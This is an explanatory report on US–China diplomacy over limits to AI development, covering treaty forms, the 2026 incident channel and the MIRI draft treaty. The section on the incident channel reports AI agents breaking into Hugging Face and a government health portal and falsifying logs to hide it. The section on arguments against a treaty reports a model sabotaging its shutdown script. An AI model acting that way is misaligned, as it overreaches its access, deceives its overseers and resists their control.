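# Negotiating international limits on technology between democracies and China

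## What an international limit is, and what governments have agreed on AI so far

An international limit on a technology is an agreement among states not to develop it, or not to develop it past a stated point. States have made such agreements about germ weapons and the size of nuclear tests, but not about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and politicians want a limit on AI because they fear that AI systems will become too capable for people to control. It would achieve little unless the United States and China both joined, since companies in those two countries build the most capable systems. The United States is a competitive democracy and China is a one-party state, and each sees AI as a strategic advantage over the other. As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious accidents, but neither has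 agreed to build less AI or to build it more slowly.

### Kinds of limit

The strictest kind of international limit is a ban. For example, states that join the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons.

A quantitative ceiling allows an activity up to a set amount. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both kept designing warheads but could no longer test the largest ones at full power. Proposals for a ceiling on AI often limit compute, the computing power used to train a model.

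A moratorium is a limit that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated over a permanent ban. The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union began testing again.

A rule on how a technology is used does not limit its development. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them, and several did. Likewise, two governments could promise never to let an AI system launch a nuclear missile and still let their companies train models of any size.

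People often treat these kinds of limit as one in public debate. In November 2026, the US broadcaster VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, had written that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The first is a moratorium and the second is a ban, and a country could accept either without the other. Both would be purely national until another country agreed to match them.

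### From talks to a working agreement

A treaty starts from a shared aim, which can be quite vague. Negotiators then write a text that specifies what the parties may not do and how to count it. Representatives sign the finished text. Signing alone does not put the full treaty into force, but a state that has signed should not undermine the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to be bound by it.

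The next step is ratification, the formal consent to take on the legal duty. In the United States, the president needs the agreement of two-thirds of the senators present. In China, the decision lies with the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body. Governments then pass national laws that turn their promise to each other into a duty on people and firms. This would matter a great deal for AI because private companies build most of it. Finally, the parties need a way to check on each other and some idea of how they will respond to a breach, whether by complaining, imposing sanctions, or leaving the treaty.

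The test treaty of 1974 took sixteen years to get through these steps. Both governments signed it that July, with the limit set at 150 kilotons, and soon said they would respect that limit. But American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance, and the Senate did not consent until 1990, after the two governments had agreed on ways to take measurements at each other's test sites.

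A declaration is a text that governments agree on and publish without taking on any legal duty, so nobody has to ratify it and a government that ignores it breaks no law. This also makes declarations quick. They can still be useful as a first statement of a shared aim, and sometimes lead to a treaty. The separate accounts that two governments publish after a meeting, which need not match, are weaker than a joint declaration. One official's spoken description of what the leaders said to each other is weaker still. Nearly everything that the United States and China have agreed about AI takes one of these last two forms.

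### Why AI comes down to two countries

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A company makes such a model by training a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, to predict text and other data. It then trains the network further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. Both stages use computing power, or compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A large training run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few firms can pay for the chips, electricity and staff.

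Most of those firms are American, and most of the rest are Chinese. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. The United States tries to keep its lead with export controls, national rules that restrict sales abroad. The best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, which its American maker, Nvidia, ranks in its second tier.

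The controls have left gaps. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports these figures and says American officials are now targeting both routes.

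### Talks under Biden, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had arranged them at a meeting in California six months earlier. The delegations issued no joint text. In their separate accounts, the Americans complained of Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained of American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round while Biden was in office.

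Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one substantive statement. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It is a narrow rule on use. Neither government had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision, so the promise required them to give up little, and no treaty text or method of checking followed.

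### Three meetings with Trump, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The first meeting, in Beijing in mid-May, was mostly about trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists two new boards for trade and investment, an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and yearly farm purchases of at least $17 billion, but nothing on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the May and September meetings together produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, but the written commitments to do so date from September.

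The AI talks between the US and China grew out of their trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side, and their teams held a session on AI during the round just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats had led the earlier AI talks in Geneva. A drawback of tying AI to trade is that the AI talks might well end if the trade truce, which now runs to 10 January 2027, collapses.

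Xi was at the White House on 24 September, and late the next day the White House published what the two sides had agreed. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, sets out the terms:

- a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November;
- a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents;
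- the use of the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, in place of "artificial intelligence".

According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry published the same two commitments in nearly the same words, but kept using the term "AI". Small differences like this arise when each government writes its own account of a deal.

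Neither commitment restrains anyone's research. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The text may be thin partly because it was written in haste. A person involved on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two countries would take up specifics in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The account named three likely subjects. The first was a common scale for grading risks, so that both sides mean the same thing by a "major" risk. The second was a set of rules for reporting incidents, covering which events to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The third was a place for AI within wider exchanges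 in which more countries have a voice.

Bessent described a somewhat different agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the official Chinese account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration repeating that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. The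 summary in *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, does not mention AI.

### The oral understanding on military decisions

The most concrete result from Shenzhen has not been published. On 20 November Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

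Bessent's wording, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), changes within a few sentences. He says first that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that it must not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require a person to be involved in every target that a drone picks, while the last would let a general approve an offensive and leave the rest to software. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, raised the same problem and noted that the Chinese foreign ministry had written about human control over AI without mentioning any restriction on military systems.

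China has confirmed the general idea, but only an American official has described a military rule. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. If the official's description is right, the understanding is broader than the nuclear sentence of 2024 but weaker in form, since both governments included that sentence in their accounts. It is also another rule on how AI is used. Bessent said it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and in the same interview he argued that American labs must keep their lead.

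### What became of the dialogue and the channel

It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultations. As of 5 December, there is no public confirmation that they met that day and no published result. The session may have taken place without an announcement or been postponed. Or the two governments may count the Shenzhen meeting itself as the November exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue.

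The United States and China have committed to an incident channel, but neither government has announced that it is open, and there is no public sign that anyone has used it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would trigger the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The November meetings produced no public answer to either question.

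Two incidents in 2026 show the need for an international limit. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, often online.) Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists what would happen if such agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would persuade the other that the intrusion was an accident.

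Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel between the two governments to work, each would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages.

The Australian case supports Triolo's first point. The agent entered the portal in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A government cannot warn another about something its own companies have not told it. This delay occurred even though the two countries are allies and military suspicion was not an obstacle.

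Experts do not yet agree on the threshold for using the channel either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to cover incidents with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo would use it as soon as an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. This lower threshold would produce many more calls, including some about events that do no damage, and each call would reveal something about what a company's models can do.

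Meanwhile, the rivalry over chips has intensified. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules against remote access to advanced chips, which is how Chinese firms rent compute abroad. China's commerce ministry said the rules violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium and other minerals, which suggests it wants to preserve the truce for now. By 1 December the ministry was protesting again, about both the compute rules and American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*.

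The next occasion is the summit of the G20, the group of major economies, near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a Russian report of 5 December. A day earlier he had told reporters only that China would send someone. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists the main themes as deregulation, energy security and new technologies, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any progress on the channel is therefore more likely to come from a private meeting between the two leaders than from the summit. The tariff cuts and the trade truce are also pending until that meeting.

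### Wider efforts

Other governments, and the United Nations, have been working on AI as well. None of their texts limits its development either.

The series of international AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there stating that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It remains one of the few texts on AI risk that both the United States and China have signed.

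The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to setting a limit. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the promise has no legal force.

After that, the summits moved away from safety. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States and China both supported a declaration that was largely about spreading the benefits of AI.

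The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts are to report on what research has established about the opportunities and risks of AI, somewhat as climate scientists do for the climate talks. The panel may not prescribe policy or cover military AI. Even so, the United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promise to share alerts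 overlaps with the US-China channel, but the two are currently not connected.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). A year is very short by the standard of the test treaty, and only days earlier Trump had told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The framework Guterres called for could include a ceiling on AI development, but governments would first have to agree that they want one.

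## The view that binding limits should be negotiated with China now

Some researchers and AI company employees think that the United States and China should both want a limit on AI development, and should start working towards one now despite their rivalry. Their reasoning is largely the same, but they differ on how much to ask for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty that would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Others only want governments to prepare for a slowdown in case one is needed.

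### The case for a treaty

The argument starts from harms that would cross borders. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that AI systems that caused mass unemployment, helped terrorists or went rogue would bring global turmoil regardless of which country built them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the MIRI draft) that superintelligence could well lead to human extinction, because nobody knows how to make such a system reliably share human aims. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act.

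Chinese leaders could accept this premise for selfish reasons, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. The Communist Party mainly wants to keep power, and a rogue AI system that caused chaos across China would threaten it. The think tank suspects that Beijing worries less about Chinese labs, which it believes it can handle, than about an American lab that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. That is a guess about Chinese thinking, though Xi has publicly called for AI to stay under human control.

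One country's restraint would achieve little by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a company in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. AI companies face the same problem with each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each loses by holding back alone.

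Opponents of a slowdown use this premise too. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Supporters of a treaty reply that this is a reason to ask China to pause as well.

The two governments also would not have to trust each other if each could check on the other, for example by placing inspectors inside AI companies and tracking advanced chips. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals on this basis. Scher and colleagues think past treaties show that similar mechanisms are feasible, but not that they would work for AI.

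Supporters of negotiating now argue that delay would make limits harder to enforce. Chips spread, and governments may start building secret data centres. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, the authorities have to control how people run it as well as who trains the next one.

This argument depends on its first premise. A government that thinks a loss of control is unlikely, or that fears its rival's lead more, could accept every other step and still prefer to race.

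### Who should decide

Another argument is that it is undemocratic for a few companies to decide, as they largely do now, how fast AI advances when people everywhere will live with the results. Scher and colleagues think that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it.

Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, has argued that democratic processes, not individual labs, should decide the pace of AI. He would start with disclosure at home, since voters and legislators cannot make decisions about training runs and risks they don't know about. Choussat and Khoja add that a slower pace would give American voters and Congress time to decide how to share AI's benefits and how much its developers should disclose.

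A national debate would leave out most of the people affected. American voters can press Congress to restrain American companies, but people in Brazil or Nigeria would face the same dangers and cannot vote in American elections. This is an argument for holding an international debate before the companies settle the matter, possibly within the global framework that Guterres wants. More than 50,000 people, according to the Center for AI Safety, have signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and "strong public buy-in". The letter does not specify which public must agree or how to measure its support.

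A treaty between the American and Chinese governments would fall well short of this ideal. Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, and under the MIRI draft other member countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them. A treaty would still move the decision from company executives to governments, one of which has to face elections.

### Who holds the view, and in what form

The best-known statement is a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research and capabilities could then outgrow people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

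The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the text. Andrew Trask, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, estimated that nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

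The petition is good evidence that many people who build frontier AI are worried about its speed, but much weaker evidence that they want a treaty. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Some signers go further than the petition in their own comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another signer from OpenAI opposes stopping at all. Both could sign because the petition asks for the option to slow down and leaves open whether anyone should use it. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the petition downplayed the danger.

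The Center for American Progress wanted the two governments to start talking about pacing in September, and said that nobody should expect a treaty from that meeting. It proposed five results:

- an emergency line for AI safety concerns;
- an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, as distinct from mere competition;
- a working group with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control;
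- a joint statement by the two presidents.

Of these, the two governments agreed later that month only on the incident channel and a deadline for further talks.

Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, want actual limits, mainly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. They would restrict AI research by autonomous agents and could also limit post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text and other data. Training for safety or for narrow scientific uses could continue. They think a slowdown is technically possible today and lacks only political will, which they expect a serious shock to create.

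### The MIRI draft

MIRI's researchers published their draft agreement in November 2025. Its fifteen articles draw heavily on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Members would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

Nobody can safely test whether a model meets that definition. In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the authors explain that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. They can estimate the compute in advance. The draft therefore sets these thresholds:

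- Above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who can allow only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train freely.
- Post-training has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP, which also covers any further training of models that existed before the agreement.

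These limits are low. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP training run costs around a million dollars, and by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times as much compute. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models, and its technical body could permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

### Three training runs

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. The draft assumes that an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training. That comes to roughly 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day, which gives the following results for three invented runs.

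| Training run | Total compute | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 100 H100s for 30 days | 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| 8 H100s for 7 days | 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | Free |

The largest of these runs crosses the legal limit on its twelfth day. In total, it uses close to the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would reach the limit in about three hours.

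The 100-chip run is legal only if it trains a model from scratch. If a company spent the same month improving an existing model, it would break the 10²³ ceiling on post-training. The smallest run needs no permission, and its owner could keep the chips in an office, because the draft requires monitored facilities only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

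### Research, membership and enforcement

A limit on compute would not last if researchers kept finding ways to train more capable AI with less compute. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned work. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

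The United States and China would administer the treaty through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. They could later add other countries to the council, and any country could join the treaty. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the terms without formally joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. MIRI also suggests banning imports of those countries' AI services, and would let countries that joined use the members' computing clusters for beneficial purposes.

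A member facing a complaint would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order extra monitoring, make the member give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb its facilities, even in a country that had not joined.

This arrangement is weakest between China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. The council needs consensus to order a short-notice inspection, so either country could block one on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services and the right to act alone. In effect, each would be promising not to retaliate if the other destroyed one of its data centres on credible evidence of a violation. It is hard to imagine either government keeping that promise.

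The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits: researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, governments have strong controls against misuse, and a globally monitored project takes over development. But the treaty's articles include none of these conditions, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely. This makes the draft closer to a ban than a moratorium. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

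According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments are unlikely to sign such an agreement soon. It describes a gradual path, starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only afterwards negotiate limits. The incident channel resembles part of the second step, but neither government has offered to announce its training runs.

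### Difficulties that the authors acknowledge

**Algorithms that need less compute.** The draft uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in about four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. A month after publishing the draft, MIRI released *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. That would shorten the four years to between 13 and 20 months. Epoch AI, a research group, also finds a fast decline but considers all such estimates extremely uncertain.

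MIRI replies that the research ban would slow this trend, and that the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days in an emergency. But the ban might miss part of the cause. Epoch AI thinks most of the gains may come from better training data, and MIRI says its draft only partly restricts improvements in data. MIRI also calls the 10²⁴ limit a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available when the treaty starts.

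A treaty negotiated now would probably have to go further than the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By July 2026, leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can do this, a treaty must govern how people use them as well as how they train new ones, and that this would take more invasive measures.

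Inspectors can count chips, but they would find it much harder to police research ideas. The authors reply that, by their estimate, the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview these staff, protect whistleblowers and pay former AI developers to do safer research. These measures might well stop large projects, which need many people and chips. But the authors admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

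The ban would also create a political problem for democracies, which would have to punish people for publishing or teaching certain ideas about software. American law already treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse these powers, but they consider a superintelligence controlled by a few people a greater threat to freedom.

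The Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept the number of nuclear powers low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built the bomb. MIRI's draft agreement could not survive even one such failure, since MIRI thinks a single superintelligence could kill everyone. MIRI answers that a country outside the agreement would struggle to get advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of those chips. This is a good answer for most countries as long as frontier AI needs thousands of advanced chips, but training methods that need fewer chips would weaken it.

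The fallback is pressure, which has a less encouraging record. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how to treat a country that defies the rules, but the draft's commentary concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea. That leaves force, which would be far more dangerous to use against a nuclear-armed state.

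## The view that democracies should keep their lead, and negotiate later or not at all

Many opponents of a treaty with China agree that AI is dangerous but doubt that an agreement would make it safer, or that the United States could get a good one today. Some want no negotiated limits, and others would negotiate once the United States is further ahead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants democracies to slow down their own companies first, then include China to the extent that others can check what it does. Export controls matter to most of these plans because the United States can impose them without China's consent.

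### Refusing a deal

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject any negotiated limit. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

Supporters of this view expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this to Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet breaches of nuclear agreements. The German example fits badly, since Germany began its secret rearmament in the 1920s, when it was a democracy. But the legal difference matters, because a Chinese engineer who wanted to expose cheating would have no independent court to turn to.

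Advocates of keeping the lead also argue that a slowdown helps whoever is behind. If China trails the United States by eight months and both countries agree to stop at the level American companies have already reached, China could catch up in eight months without breaking any rule. Supporters of a treaty accept this drawback because they fear superintelligence more than they fear China catching up.

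Their last objection is that inspectors cannot count AI as they can count weapons. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and the data centre looks the same either way. Countries compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these is suited to inspections or caps. They would rather keep chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and expertise away from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

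Dodge and Hochberg's proposal to control even the chips already in circulation weakens the objection about counting. A government able to do that would know roughly how many chips its rival has, which is most of what it needs to check a ceiling on compute. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing, and that is harder. China can also evade a policy of denying it chips, as its smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad show.

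The article is weakest on the danger that worries treaty supporters most, which is losing control of AI models. It describes a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told the model to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a sign that models are starting to protect themselves, and then conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible. They never explain how going faster would help Americans control their own models.

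### The American government's position

President Trump also rejects international limits, mainly for the sake of growth. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would not stifle AI, which he called "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'* reports that he called international control a "globalist scheme" and compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. Days earlier, the leaders of more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures.

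The other reason is the AI race with China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*).

The government accepts some oversight, provided that Americans do it. On 29 September six technology executives, including the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on frontier AI. Under it, companies are to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. The accord is not legally binding, though its measures could later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. At the APEC summit in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good"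 but said its bad elements needed careful management.

He has been less consistent about China. In early October, barely a week after agreeing to the incident channel, he rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His chip policy has not been consistent with a race either. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that he was open to selling H200 chips to China and had held back from harsher measures against smuggling. One reason is that China can cut off the rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. American data centres also use many Chinese components. The United States therefore already depends on a bargain with Beijing while competing against it.

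Guterres answered Trump's position at the same assembly. He recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union had come to see that they needed to manage shared dangers, and urged Washington and Beijing to do the same. His point is hard to dismiss if the danger is an accident, because a voluntary accord among American companies offers no protection against a Chinese model that escapes control.

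### Pressure first, then a deal

McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under Biden, hopes for an agreement eventually but thinks Beijing would not negotiate one in good faith now. McGuire set out this view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing is keen on AI arms control because it plans to cheat, while McGuire thinks Beijing distrusts arms control altogether. He notes that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and have linked Soviet concessions to the Soviet Union's decline. China's conduct so far fits McGuire's account better, since Beijing has proposed new international bodies for AI but no ceiling on its own models.

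McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. The United States could loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope it behaves well. It could wait for an AI scare on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis, after which Washington and Moscow quickly agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. Or it could close every gap in the controls, which he recommends. He estimates that this would extend the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24 months.

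If the United States kept its lead, Chinese leaders would have reason to fear American models and would want an agreement that restrained those models. They would also be more likely to keep the agreement, because they would expect superior American AI to catch any cheating. In the meantime, the two governments would discuss only safety, not export controls.

The main objection to this approach is that it takes away Beijing's reason to agree. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and proposes using the threat of trade restrictions to win limits on both sides. That threat works only if the United States is willing to drop it in return for something. McGuire refuses to negotiate over the controls, so a deal would give China only limits on American models.

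The United States might no longer make even that offer once its lead had grown. American officials already say they cannot slow down with a lead of a few months, and it is unclear why a two-year lead would make them more willing. McGuire explains why China would want a deal at that point but doesn't explain why the United States would still offer one.

A large lead could also be dangerous in itself. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) warns that Beijing might see such a lead as a reason to act before it was too late. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which suggested that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if they thought American companies were about to build human-level AI.

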